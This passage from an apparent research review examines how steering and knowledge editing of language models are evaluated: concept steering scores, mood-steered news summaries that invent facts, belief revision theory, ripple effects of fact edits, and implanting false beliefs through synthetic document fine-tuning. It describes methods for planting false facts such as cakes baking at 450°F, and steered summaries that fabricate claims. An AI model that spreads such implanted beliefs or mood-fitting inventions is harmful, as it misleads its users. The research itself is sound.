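The two topics compete less directly in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026). The requests were deliberately vague, such as "Tell a story" or "Describe a place", and the targets were 60 everyday concepts such as carrots. A story can easily be about a carrot, so a steered model could express the target without abandoning the request.

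Steered base models, which have only learned to continue text, often abandoned the text they were given. One wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over. Across the experiments, the more a text was about the concept, the less it tended to follow the instruction. Repetitive texts contribute to this correlation, so it doesn't prove that one topic inevitably displaces another. Fine-tuned models sometimes followed the instruction and included the concept. When one had to describe a sound with socks as the target, it wrote "Softly rustling fabric, like the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer".

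Instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to do what users ask, did the opposite. Under activation steering, their responses followed the prompt but mostly left out the concept, and their concept scores were barely above those of unsteered models. If instruction relevance were the only measure, this failure would look like excellent preservation.

Instruction tuning doesn't always make models resistant to steering, though Macocco and colleagues conclude that it has this effect. Golden Gate Claude was an instruction-following assistant. Xenos and colleagues also steered an instruction-following version of Qwen3-8B with Linear-AcT, one of the methods that failed in Macocco and colleagues' study, and raised its AxBench score from 0.15 to 0.58. They chose the steering strength separately for each concept, which may account for much of the difference between the two studies. TheyCHOSE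 it using the same scores they reported, so the 0.58 is probably somewhat too high, but this is very unlikely to explain the whole rise.

### What people take relevance to mean

Macocco and colleagues also scored 1,200 texts themselves, using the instructions they had given the judge. To measure agreement, they used a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. Kappa was 0.779 for concept, 0.620 for fluency and only 0.456 for instruction following.

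Much of the disagreement came from 176 texts that the judge rated as strongly related to the request and the researchers rated as weakly related. In a typical case, the prompt was "Explain a belief" and the reply explained what a belief is, without explaining any particular belief. The researchers seem to have rated whether the model did what the prompt requested, while the judge accepted a reply on the right subject. The judge's scores were also high overall, with 72% of all texts getting the top score for instruction following.

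Embedding similarity has a related weakness. When a model answered "Tell a secret" with "I don't have secrets to share", the reply was very similar to the request but did not fulfil it.

Xenos and colleagues found a different ambiguity when they had 23 people rate 296 replies. AxBench gives the top concept score for "stronger and more natural integration", and raters kept marking replies down because the concept didn't suit the request. The researchers therefore specified that "natural" refers only to how the concept fits into the sentences. They explain that raters would otherwise penalise the out-of-place insertions that steering is supposed to produce.

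The clarified wording makes the human scores comparable with the judge's, because AxBench's concept judge never sees the request. It also removes the only place where people were expressing a reasonable complaint. A sentence about the bridge can be grammatical, vivid and smoothly connected to its neighbours but still not belong in a recipe, and raters can no longer mark it down for that.

Under these rules, the new method improved the concept score, but its replies were less relevant than the unsteered model's for 41% of the instructions.

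### When the topic is the contamination

In another experiment, Xenos and colleagues tried to keep topic out of the steering vector. For instance, if most of the examples of praise are about cooking, the steered model may bring up cooking when it answers a question about tax.

The refined vector is meant to prevent this. Let $\boldsymbol{\mu}_t$ be the average activation for the target concept, and let $\boldsymbol{\mu}_G$ be the average of such averages over all the concepts in the dataset. The calculation has three steps:

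1. Subtract one from the other to get $\boldsymbol{\delta}_t = \boldsymbol{\mu}_t - \boldsymbol{\mu}_G$. This could already serve as a steering vector.
2. For every concept $c$, compute a matrix $\mathbf{S}_c$ that records how far its examples lie from $\boldsymbol{\mu}_G$ in each direction. Then compare the target with the average of the others:

$$\mathbf{A}_t = \mathbf{S}_t - r\,\overline{\mathbf{S}}_{\text{others}}$$

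3. Find the few directions in which $\mathbf{A}_t$ is largest, and keep only the part of $\boldsymbol{\delta}_t$ that lies along them.

The number $r$ sets how heavily the other concepts count. A direction is kept if the target's examples stand out along it and examples of other concepts mostly don't.

To test this, the researchers sorted AxBench instructions into five groups by topic and built two training sets of equal size for ten concepts. One set had a natural mixture of topics, while about 90% of the other came from a single group, the planted topic. With the skewed set, the simple vector $\boldsymbol{\delta}_t$ pointed largely toward the planted topic, with a cosine similarity of 0.849, where 1 means the same direction. Its AxBench score fell 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306. The refined vector was nearly unrelated to the planted topic, with a cosine similarity of 0.071, and its score fell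 12%, to 0.543. When the researchers used the topic labels to remove the planted direction from the simple vector, it scored 0.583.

The planted topic was an accident of the examples, whereas the researchers chose the bridge as their topic. They can't tell from the activations alone whether a topic was intended. In the refined method, what gets removed from a concept's vector depends on the other concepts in the dataset. If these include Alcatraz and Ghirardelli Square, the calculation will tend to remove San Francisco from the bridge's vector because the concepts share it, but San Francisco will probably stay in if the others are all about programming and medicine. Either result could be right, depending on whether the person who asked for the bridge also wanted the city.

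The judge's instructions make a similar distinction. For emotions and personality traits, Xenos and colleagues told the judge that strongly expressing the target is not drift, so a story about shopping can be angry and still be on topic. For AxBench's concepts, they kept its original relevance prompt, which has no such allowance. One would be hard to write for topics, because if talking about the bridge never counted as drift, a history of the bridge would count as a relevant answer to a request for pretzels.

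### Relevance as a substitute for preservation

Instruction relevance has advantages over content preservation when the target is a topic. It compares the reply with the request, so it doesn't penalise a love story for differing from the one the model would have written without steering. It does penalise a reply that gives the history of the bridge instead of a love story, which a test of only topic and fluency would accept. Bas and Novak used a relevance score to find that steered models were performing a trait instead of answering the question.

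In their longest experiment, Xenos and colleagues steered conversations of 20 turns. After the first turn they scored only concept and fluency, because later questions depended on earlier replies. Over the conversations, the share of replies that passed both tests fell from 93% to 80% with their method and from 91% to 71% with a system prompt. They conclude that steering had overtaken prompting. But neither test checks whether a reply answers the question, so a model that responded to every later question with another paragraph about the bridge would have scored 100%.

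Relevance rewards inserted mentions, which is the usual objection to it. A model can write its normal answer, add a sentence about the bridge and score 1.5 out of 2. I think whether this is a fault depends on who asked for the topic. A company that wants its assistant to mention a museum's wedding packages may want exactly one sentence about them, but someone who asked for a story on the theme of the bridge would be disappointed with one. AxBench tests both requests the same way because its concepts come without a stated purpose.

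The more serious problem is that a reply can be relevant just by staying on the subject of the request, even if everything else changes, including whether the answer is true. A recipe with the wrong oven temperature is as relevant as one with the right temperature, and an answer that described natural selection as a party with enthusiastic participants got half marks. This hardly matters for a love story, but a reply to a request for a recipe or a fact can be fully relevant and still useless to the user.

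Part of this is easy to fix. A judge could decide whether the reply does what the request asks, as the human raters in Macocco and colleagues' study apparently did. The judge would also have to see the request and the topic together to tell a recipe that only mentions the bridge from one in which the bridge plays a part. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini couldn't do this reliably in a single prompt, but today's models are much better at following such instructions.

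### How newer test suites handle it

Two newer suites also score instruction following, but they use the score in very different ways. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents SteerEval, which scores concept, instruction following and fluency from 0 to 4 and again takes the harmonic mean. SteerEval mostly avoids competition between topics because its three main domains are personality, sentiment and features of language. A model can sound independent or enthusiastic while discussing whatever the user asked about. The researchers also rewrote the test questions so that their wording alone wouldn't prompt the target.

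Each target comes at three levels of detail. For personality, the broadest target might be to express autonomy, the next to do so by describing choices as one's own, and the most detailed to use the word "self-authored". On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the difference of means scored 3.10 for personality at the broadest level, slightly above a simple prompt at 2.99. At the most detailed level, it scored 0.05 and the prompt scored 3.17. Steering seems to be good at giving a whole reply a certain character but very poor at inserting a particular word. If that carries over to topics, a vector would be a poor way to get a single well-placed mention of the bridge.

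The suite by Yang and colleagues includes AxBench-style concepts. It uses the harmonic mean to choose a steering strength, then also counts lost relevance as one of eleven side effects. For each side effect, it compares the steered model with the unsteered one on the same prompts, which corrects for requests that the model would have answered badly anyway. Relevance can be more fragile than the concept score. When the researchers switched from English prompts to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish ones, difference-of-means steering raised the concept score by the same 0.31 points, but the loss of relevance grew from 0.27 to 0.61.

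Relevance, however, has a weight of only one eleventh in the combined measure of side effects. A model that ignored every request but did as well as before on the other ten measures would have a combined side effect of at most 0.09. A-PSR, which usually stayed on the subject, had a combined side effect of 0.12 on the larger Gemma model. The model that ignored every request would score 0 under AxBench's harmonic mean.

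## Summaries steered toward a topic or a mood

Instruction relevance does not measure whether a reply is true. Truth is easier to check in a summary, because we can compare it with the source document, which stays the same whichever topic or mood someone steers the summary toward.

The usual standard is faithfulness: whether the document supports everything in the summary. A faithful summary may leave things out, as every summary does, but it may not add anything. If $D$ is the document and $y$ the summary, faithfulness requires only

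$$D \models y$$

whereas full content preservation also required the reverse. Two summaries can therefore both be faithful even if neither follows from the other.

This removes part of the conflict between the target and the standard. Suppose the target requires the summary $y$ to support some claim $t$, so that $y \models t$. If $y$ is faithful to the document $D$, then $D \models t$ as well. So steering can succeed without adding unsupported claims only if the document already supports $t$.

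### Two summaries of one article

Bahrainian, Feucht and Eickhoff (2022), in *NEWTS*, collected two summaries for each of 3,000 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. They identified 50 topics, such as court cases, fires and air travel, using latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together and estimates each group's share of a text. They then chose articles in which two of these topics each had a share above 10% and a combined share above 30%. Both summaries can be faithful because each article had enough material on both topics.

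Crowdworkers read an article and descriptions of its two topics, then wrote a summary of at least three sentences for each topic, avoiding the other as far as possible. One article was about Marco Rubio, who was running for US president. In the election summary, he has large donations but faces other well-funded Republicans. In the marriage law summary, he believes that people are born gay or straight, disagrees with gay marriage, and wants state legislators rather than courts to decide on it. The summaries have little in common except Rubio, so if one were the baseline for the other, content preservation would be close to zero, though that wouldn't be a fault in either.

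According to *Logit Reweighting for Topic-Focused Summarization* (2025), the summaries are only about 12% as long as the articles, so they have to leave most things out. When three judges saw a topic, a summary written for it and an ordinary summary of the same article, they identified the one written for the topic 93% of the time.

The summaries aren't perfectly faithful. Bahrainian and colleagues screened them with a program that checked their length, grammar, topic and names, and whether they copied whole sentences, but didn't check each claim against the article. In one example, the article mentions bitcoin's "potential to serve as a store of value", but the summary calls it a store of value.

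### Steering thirteen models

Braun and colleagues used NEWTS to test difference-of-means steering on thirteen models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They also used a dataset of short chats and one of scientific papers. They tried eleven steering strengths from −5 to 5, usually with 250 documents for each setting, and measured four things:

- **Topic:** LDA's estimate of the target topic's share of the summary, averaged with counts of words typical of the topic.
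- **Sentiment:** the average of two scores from −1 to 1, one based on a word list and the other from a trained classifier.
- **Readability:** two trained models, one of which estimates the US school grade needed to read the text.
- **Quality:** how fluent and repetitive the summary is, and how closely it matches a human-written reference. For the match they used BERTScore and ROUGE, which counts shared words much as BLEU does.

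The table shows results on NEWTS for Llama 1B, the smallest Llama model. The prompts call for a focus on the topic, positive outcomes or simple language, and positive steering strengths push the summaries in the same direction.

| Target | Strength −2 | No steering | Prompt only | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Sentiment | −0.55 | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
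| School grade | 14.29 | 12.58 | 10.35 | 10.24 | 11.10 |

Steering at strength 1 had about as much effect as prompting. Strength 2 had a much larger effect on topic and sentiment, but it made the language slightly harder again. On larger models, prompting matched steering and hardly affected quality on any of them.

Combining steering with a prompt gave the strongest control. To reach a sentiment of about 0.5, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model needed a steering strength of 0.5 with a matching prompt and about 1.5 without one. Braun and colleagues recommend the combination at moderate strengths, since at higher ones it can damage the text more than steering alone. Steering may also work less well in summaries when the vector comes from a different kind of task. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports that trait expression dropped significantly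 when vectors made from style prompts were applied to summaries and emails.

The sentiment score of 0.79 is a strange result for news, even though it looks like a success. Without steering, the scores had a spread of 0.5 around their average, presumably because some articles contained good news and others bad news. At strength 2 the spread was only 0.1, and nearly every summary was very positive, whatever had happened. With the prompt, the spread was still 0.4. A faithful summary of a disaster should usually sound worse than one of a wedding, even if someone has asked for both to be as positive as possible.

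The topic results are less worrying, partly because the test was easier. Braun and colleagues apparently steered toward each article's main topic, so the article supplied plenty of true material for the summary. Steering toward a topic that the article barely mentions would better test whether the model makes things up.

### What overlap with a reference measures

ROUGE and BERTScore compare a summary with a reference, which is only one of many faithful summaries. If the reference is about Rubio's campaign, a flawless summary of his views on marriage will score badly, even though selecting different content is legitimate. Both metrics may also penalize fabrication too little, as BLEU does with reversed claims.

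Writing a separate reference summary for each target helps. When Bahrainian and colleagues gave the summarisation model ProphetNet a sentence describing the topic, its average topic score rose from 0.13 to 0.16, and its ROUGE score against the matching references rose from 30.2 to 31.4. But the NEWTS dataset has no references written to sound positive or negative. Braun and colleagues found that even prompting for sentiment slightly lowered the overlap scores, which they attribute to the neutral references.

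They also had GPT-5 mini rate the faithfulness of a sample of summaries, apparently ones steered for readability, on a scale from 0 to 1. Between strengths 0 and 1, faithfulness hardly changed (0.93 to 0.92), but BERTScore fell from 0.60 to 0.54. Between strengths 1 and 2, faithfulness dropped to 0.69 and BERTScore to 0.45. The researchers conclude that the two measures agree, which is true over the whole range. At the moderate strengths people would use, though, much of the drop in BERTScore didn't reflect a loss of faithfulness.

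### Inventions that fit the mood

At high steering strengths, the models began to invent facts that fit the target. Braun and colleagues call these "attribute-congruent hallucinations". To see how common they were, people checked 25 summaries in each setting and counted contradictions with the source article. The steered summaries used strengths of 1.5 and −1.5.

| Model | No steering | Simpler language | Harder language | More positive | More negative |
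|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Llama 8B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

That makes 26 contradictions per 100 summaries steered for sentiment, 15 per 100 steered for readability and 10 per 100 without steering. The samples are small, and a strength of 1.5 may not steer equally hard toward both targets. The count also leaves out claims that the article neither supports nor contradicts, so it probably understates how much the models made up.

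Braun and colleagues attribute the difference to the target, because a model steered to summarise bad news positively must invent something. That fits the entailment argument, but how they made the vectors may also have contributed. For readability, they had a model write a short article and then summarise the same content in simple and in sophisticated language. For sentiment, they used pairs of single sentences on the same topic, one positive and one negative. Such sentences can make opposite claims, as "slow service" and "quick service" do, so the sentiment vector may have captured a change of facts as well as mood. Pairs of faithful summaries that select different facts from one article might give a safer vector, but the paper doesn't test this.

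The prompt also had an advantage, because one version asked the model to emphasise favourable details "presented in the article", and a vector made from isolated sentences can't contain that restriction.

The appendix includes Llama 1B's summaries of an article about the airline Finnair. In July 2014, Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 crashed in eastern Ukraine, apparently shot down. MTV Uutiset, a Finnish news outlet, reported that Finnair denied having used Ukrainian airspace since the spring, although a flight-tracking site showed two of its planes crossing the country that day. The next day Finnair tweeted "We were wrong. Apologies!", which the travel blog Live from a Lounge (2014) quoted.

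The paper prints the summaries but not the source article, so the marks below are judgements based on these reports and the unsteered summary. A statement is marked "selected" if it is probably true to the source, "recoloured" if it adds a mood to something true, and "fabricated" if it is probably false.

| Strength | Statement in the summary | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Finnair "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers" | Fabricated | Its reassurance was wrong, and it had to withdraw it |
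| 1.5 | It was "quick to admit that they didn't fly over Ukraine" | Fabricated | It admitted that it did |
| 1.5 | It has decided not to use Ukrainian airspace for now | Selected | The unsteered summary includes this decision |
| 1.5 | The decision "is a great relief for passengers" | Recoloured | The decision is real, but the relief is added |
| −1.5 | The accusation caused "widespread outrage and damage to its reputation" | Recoloured | There was criticism, but this makes it much worse |
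| −1.5 | Finnair apologised "for the lack of flights in Ukraine" | Fabricated | It apologised for its false denial |
| −1.5 | MH17 crashed in western Ukraine | Fabricated | It crashed in the east |

Some of these errors fit the mood, but others, such as the one about the crash site, are simply mistakes by a small model under strong steering. A faithful summary could still have been positive by mentioning that Finnair corrected itself within a day, apologised and stopped flying over Ukraine.

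The unsteered summary isn't a safe baseline either. According to that summary, many people called Finnair insensitive for deciding not to fly over Ukraine. That complaint was probably about Singapore Airlines, which had to apologise for a post telling customers that its flights weren't using Ukrainian airspace (The New Daily, 2014). A steered summary that left out the complaint would have been more faithful.

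A milder example comes from Llama 8B, steered at a strength of 1 or −1 with a matching prompt. The article is about a burger named after the footballer Zlatan Ibrahimović. The negative summary mentions an "outrageous price", while the positive one leaves out the price and lists the ingredients. These differences are in selection and tone. But the negative summary also has the restaurateur justify the price by calling Ibrahimović's ego "extraordinary". In HuffPost UK's *'Le Zlatan' Burger*, the burger is described as "exceptional" and made in the player's image. So even a larger model at a moderate strength seems to have turned praise into an insult.

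### When a new angle needs new facts

The same problem arose in earlier work on news that did not use steering vectors. In *Learning to Flip the Bias of News Headlines*, Chen, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to turn left-leaning headlines into right-leaning ones and vice versa. They used 2,196 pairs of real headlines, each pair from opposing outlets covering the same event, along with sentences from the articles.

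Journalism editors judged 200 of the new headlines and found that 127 were still about the same event. Of these, 83 had the opposite bias. In one of the successes, the network changed "John McCain urges republicans not to filibuster gun control" to "John McCain has elected to avoid gun control." (A filibuster is a way of blocking a vote.) The new headline is about the same event and has the opposite bias, but it also reverses what the senator did.

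The right-leaning outlet's headline was instead about the White House trying to salvage the legislation, a fact missing from the headline about McCain. Chen and colleagues point out that bias often works by emphasising some facts and hiding others, so a program that has only the original text will often lack the facts it needs. They suggest giving it more articles about the same event. Word overlap with the real opposite headline didn't help identify the successful headlines, which had an average ROUGE score of 17, compared with 15 for the others.

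In *Controlled Neural Sentence-Level Reframing of News Articles*, Chen, Stein and colleagues (2021) tried to change the perspective of a sentence inside an article, for example from economics to crime. They removed the sentence and had a model write a new one from the sentences before and after it. Some versions of the model also received the names from the missing sentence, but none received the sentence itself, so they could keep its other facts only by luck.

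In one article, the missing sentence was about the unknown but high cost of immigration reform. For a legal perspective, the model invented the quotation "It's time for Congress to take action" and attributed it to a spokesman for the bill's sponsors. For a crime perspective, it invented a quotation from a spokesman about illegal immigration as a growing problem. The next sentence in the article put the number of people in the country illegally at perhaps six million, so a faithful sentence about the law would have been possible.

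Crowdworkers rated whether the new sentences were coherent, stayed on topic and had the right perspective. The best model overall averaged between 1.60 and 1.68 out of 2 on each measure. The crowdworkers didn't rate whether the sentences were true, and could hardly have judged that from the three sentences they saw at a time. Chen and colleagues warn that their model can produce false sentences. It had quoted John McCain as a Democratic senator from New York, when he was a Republican from Arizona. They recommend labelling such sentences as machine-made.

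### True statements in a misleading summary

A check for faithfulness would catch the invented quotations, but it wouldn't catch a misleading selection of true statements. One of the NEWTS articles reports a warning by the president of the World Bank that the United States was days away from causing a global economic disaster, because politicians hadn't agreed to raise the limit on government debt. Judging by Llama 3B's unsteered summary, the article also contains some better news. A positive summary could consist entirely of that:

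> The IMF believes the US economy is strong enough to cope with a reduction in stimulus. Talks between Democratic and Republican leaders in the Senate have begun.

If the unsteered summary is accurate, both sentences are faithful. But anyone who read only these two would think things were going fairly well.

Media bias researchers treat this as a fault in its own right. *The MediaSpin Dataset* (Verma and Jaidka, 2024) classifies the changes that news outlets made to headlines after publication by 13 types of bias, including omission, slant and sensationalism. Cutting a fact from a headline usually leaves the remaining words as true as before, so the edited headline would pass a faithfulness check.

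Checking each sentence separately makes this harder to notice. In the study of headline bias, a simple classifier told left-leaning from right-leaning sources with 89% accuracy from whole articles but 59% from single sentences, when guessing would give 50%. Longer texts give any classifier more evidence, so this doesn't prove that the bias lay in the selection. But Chen and colleagues also found that both sides used positive and negative words about equally often, and differed more in which people and places they named.

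Faithfulness is enough when the reader knows what the summary was meant to select. Someone who asks for Rubio's views on marriage won't conclude from the summary that he has no campaign donors. Mood is more of a problem, because someone who requests a positive summary may pass it on to a reader who thinks it is an ordinary one. For that reader, the summary also must not suggest an answer that the document contradicts. One could test this by asking people who had read only the summary whether the United States was close to a crisis, and comparing their answers with the article. The two sentences about the IMF and the Senate would fail this test, though they would be a good reply to someone who had asked for the good news and knew about the warning.

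## A belief as target: what else must change with one fact

We can check a summary against its source because the source stays the same. When we steer a model's belief, some of the facts we would check against have to change too. Suppose we want a language model to believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, in the sense that it answers and acts as if this were true. If the model then says that the tower is in Rome, France, it has kept the old country, which should have changed along with the city.

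### Ten questions about a tower in Rome

The request names only one fact, but it affects the answers to many questions.

| Question | Old answer | New answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which city is the Eiffel Tower in? | Paris | Rome | Must change |
| Which country is it in? | France | Italy | Must change |
| How do I get there from Rome's main station? | Travel to Paris | Take local transport | Must change |
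| What is the tallest structure in Paris? | The Eiffel Tower | The Montparnasse Tower | Must change |
| Which city is the Louvre in? | Paris | Paris | Must stay |
| What is the capital of France? | Paris | Paris | Must stay |
| What is the tower made of? | Iron | Iron | Must stay |
| Did engineers build it for the 1889 exhibition in Paris? | Yes | ? | Undetermined |
| What stands at the river end of the Champ de Mars in Paris? | The Eiffel Tower | ? | Undetermined |
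| How many people visit the tower each year? | Over six million | ? | Undetermined |

The new country, the local route and the new tallest structure are ripple effects. A score that required everything else to stay fixed would count them as damage, as it would the tip in the restaurant review. Conditional preservation therefore works here only if someone lists them first.

The undetermined answers depend on how the tower came to be in Rome. If engineers moved it there last year, it was still built for the exhibition, and its site on the Champ de Mars is now empty. If it has always stood in Rome, it was presumably built for something else. The directions are also partly undetermined. The tourist can stay in Rome, but we don't know which bus stop to send them to because the request doesn't include the tower's location within the city.

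Even the iron isn't logically guaranteed, since someone could have built a tower in Rome out of marble. The iron stays because the request gives no reason to doubt it. Philosophers and logicians call this idea minimal change, and it's harder to define precisely than it seems.

### Minimal change, and what logic leaves open

The dominant theory of belief revision comes from Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985), in *On the logic of theory change*, and goes by their initials, AGM. It represents someone's beliefs as a set of sentences $K$ that also contains everything those sentences imply. To revise $K$ by a new sentence $p$, one removes just enough that $K$ no longer implies the opposite of $p$, then adds $p$ and whatever follows:

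$$K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p$$

where $\div$ stands for removal. Let $p$ be "the tower is in Rome", and suppose $K$ contains "the tower is in Paris" and "nothing is in two cities at once". Together these imply that the tower isn't in Rome, so they can't both stay. The removal has two steps:

1. Find the largest parts of $K$ that don't imply that the tower isn't in Rome. One such part gives up the tower's being in Paris. Another keeps it and gives up the rule about two cities, which would put the tower in both.
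2. Choose the best of these parts. If several are equally good, keep only the sentences that they share.

Logic doesn't forbid putting the tower in two cities, though nobody would choose to. Gärdenfors (1992), in *Belief Revision*, gives the example of a database with four claims: all European swans are white, the bird in the trap is a swan, it comes from Sweden, and Sweden is part of Europe. If the bird turns out to be black, at least one claim must be dropped, and logic alone doesn't determine which. Similarly, a model could keep the tower in France by also placing Rome in France, and its answers about the tower would then be consistent.

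Gärdenfors explains why that would be a bad choice by appealing to informational economy, the idea that we shouldn't lose information unnecessarily. He admits that it's difficult to measure how much information a revision loses. Instead, he ranks beliefs by how entrenched they are, meaning roughly how useful they are for further reasoning, and gives up the least entrenched. "Rome is in Italy" supports many other beliefs about the Colosseum, the Italian parliament and the trains to Naples, whereas not much depends on the tower being in France. Others have proposed different principles, and *Minimal belief change, Pareto-optimality and logical consequence* (Schulte, 2002) compares several of them.

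AGM also helps with the undetermined questions. Suppose $K$ contains "engineers built the tower in Paris" and "nobody has ever moved it". Together these sentences imply that the tower is in Paris, so at least one must be removed. If they are equally entrenched, step 2 keeps only what the two options share, and the revised $K$ contains neither sentence. The right answer to the question about the exhibition would then be "I don't know", and the request would not justify a test that accepts only the old answer or one particular new answer.

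People who start with the same beliefs may also be right to revise them differently. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), Abe and Bob both expect the Liberal Party to support a steel subsidy and Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, to vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently, but Bob expects her vote only because he thinks she will vote with her party. When they learn that the party opposes the subsidy, Abe still expects her to vote for it and Bob doesn't.

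A language model might work out the Eiffel Tower's country from its city, or it might have learned "the Eiffel Tower is in France" separately from thousands of travel guides. Its answers before steering would be the same in both cases, so they can't show whether changing its belief about the city would also change its belief about the country.

### What rational revision would mean for a language model

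Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that researchers who edit facts in language models have taken on both the goals and the unsolved problems of belief revision. They list twelve problems, one of which is missing context. A typical edit pairs an input such as "The Space Needle is in" with the output "London", without a source, evidence or a conversation to help interpret it. A person who heard this claim would probably ask what had happened to the Space Needle.

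An edit may also leave many possible worlds open. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau were compatriots, they could both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. We can hardly begin to list the consequences of stranger edits. If the moon were made of cheese, for example, it is unclear whether the Apollo astronauts would have brought back cheese and told the public it was rock.

A model may not have a single set of beliefs to revise. A model trained on text by many authors may write like different kinds of author depending on the context, and an edit doesn't specify which author's beliefs should change.

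Hase and colleagues respond by replacing yes-or-no beliefs with probabilities. They built a small artificial world out of facts from Wikidata, a public database, and specified how some facts depend on others. Where people studied, for instance, affects their likely occupation. If $u$ runs over the universities a person might have attended, then

$$P(\text{politician}) = \sum_{u} P(\text{politician} \mid u)\,P(u)$$

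Suppose the new evidence makes it 95% likely that the writer Grace Stone Coates attended one university and 5% likely that she attended another. If 40% of the first university's graduates are politicians and 10% of the second's are (these numbers are invented), the probability that she is a politician should be $0.95 \times 0.40 + 0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.385$. So an answer can have a correct probability even when logic doesn't determine it.

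Hase and colleagues trained a model with 83 million parameters on sentences about this world, then edited its facts one at a time. The model got the edited fact right in every case, and its answers about other people hardly changed, so the edits were almost perfect by the usual standards of efficacy and specificity. But when an edit should have changed the most likely answer to a connected question, such as the person's occupation, the model gave the new answer only 1% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that a larger model might do better.

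### Scores that allow a tower in Rome, France

The usual standards come largely from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues built to test edits that replace a true fact with a false one. *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* (2023) explains its three scores with the Eiffel Tower:

- **Efficacy:** after "The Eiffel Tower is in", the model gives "Rome" a higher probability than "Paris".
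- **Paraphrase:** the same is true after a rewording, such as "The location of the Eiffel Tower is".
- **Neighbourhood:** after "The Louvre is in", the model still gives "Paris" a higher probability than "Rome".

Each score is the share of prompts that pass, and every edit comes with two paraphrases and ten neighbourhood prompts. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three scores, as in AxBench, so a method that also made the model place other Paris landmarks in Rome would score badly. A harder version of the neighbourhood test states the edited fact right before the prompt: "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The Louvre is in".

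These tests cover only two of the ten questions in the table above, the ones about the tower's city and the Louvre. A model can get full marks while saying both that the tower is in Rome and that it is in France. The scores also compare the probabilities of only two words, so a model passes if it gives "Rome" 2% and "Paris" 1%. Researchers still use these tests, for example in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026).

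### Testing the ripple effects

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "ripple effect" to research on fact editing in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. Usage of the term varies. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) applies it mainly to unwanted changes, which are called side effects here.

The benchmark uses facts from Wikidata and handwritten rules for 54 relations, such as mother, sibling and location. If an edit gives someone a new mother, for example, the rules determine the new siblings. There are 2,000 edits based on recent facts, 1,000 on random facts and 1,000 on facts about popular subjects. Each group averages between 19 and 27 test questions per edit.

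The table applies five of their six criteria to the tower. The questions are illustrations, but the scores are real. All but one are averages over the three groups of edits for Meng and colleagues' editing method on GPT-2. The score for other names is instead the lowest that any method got on any model.

| What the test checks | Question about the tower | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences of the edit | Which country is the tower in? | 26.5% |
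| The edit combined with a fact about the new location | Who is the mayor of the city where the tower stands? | 37.9% |
| A different subject that leads to the edited one | In which city is Gustave Eiffel's best-known structure? | 37.7% |
| Other names for the same subject | Where is La Tour Eiffel? | 86.8% |
| Other facts about the subject | How tall is the tower? | 37.6% |

The remaining criterion applies to relations that can have several right answers. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, Tyka Nelson should still be his sister.

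The last row of the table is the most surprising. Cohen and colleagues counted only questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit, so in roughly six cases out of ten, the edit made the model wrong about a fact that should have stayed the same, even though it concerned the edited subject. Neighbourhood prompts can't detect this because they are about other subjects, such as the Louvre. The method therefore missed some changes that the edit required and also made changes that it should not have.

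Across models and groups of edits, the methods that alter a model's weights averaged between 38% and 66%. Models were especially likely to miss the logical consequences of edits to popular subjects. After edits with Meng and colleagues' method, GPT-J got 53.8% of these consequences right for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Popular subjects, which would include the Eiffel Tower, had about 115 facts each in Wikidata, compared with 13 for random subjects.

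Later papers disagree about which consequences are hardest. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) singles out two-step questions and notes that accuracy falls further as steps are added, while *ChainEdit* (2025) calls logical generalization the most challenging category. Cohen and colleagues' results suggest that the hardest category depends on the method. Meng and colleagues' method did worst on logical consequences, but the MEND method got 39.1% of those right and at most 17% of the two-step questions.

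The best method left the weights unchanged and began the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact. With this method, GPT-3 averaged between 78% and 90% on the three groups. But a model can work out the consequences of something it has been told to imagine without believing it, and none of these questions challenged the model.

Cohen and colleagues also didn't test remote facts. They expect an edit to the capital of France not to change the population of Poland, but they say there are too many such facts to check and it's unclear how a program could decide which ones an edit should affect.

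### How deeply a model holds an implanted fact

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model treats an implanted fact like something it learned in its original training. It measures whether the model uses the fact in related tasks and sticks to it when challenged, and whether the model's activations for the fact resemble those for true facts.

They implanted 24 false facts, mostly one at a time, into Llama 3.3 70B. One was that cakes normally bake at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). For each fact, they first wrote a description several paragraphs long of a world where it is true, partly because changing one fact can change others. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, for example, a year on Earth might have a different length, or something might compensate and keep it the same. The description can specify which. In effect, they moved some of the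 undetermined questions into one of the other two groups before they changed the model.

They compared three methods. The first was a persuasive system prompt, the best of 20 that Claude wrote. The second was AlphaEdit, which alters weights to link a subject with a new object, much as Meng and colleagues did. The third was synthetic document fine-tuning, which trained the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that assume the fact is true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

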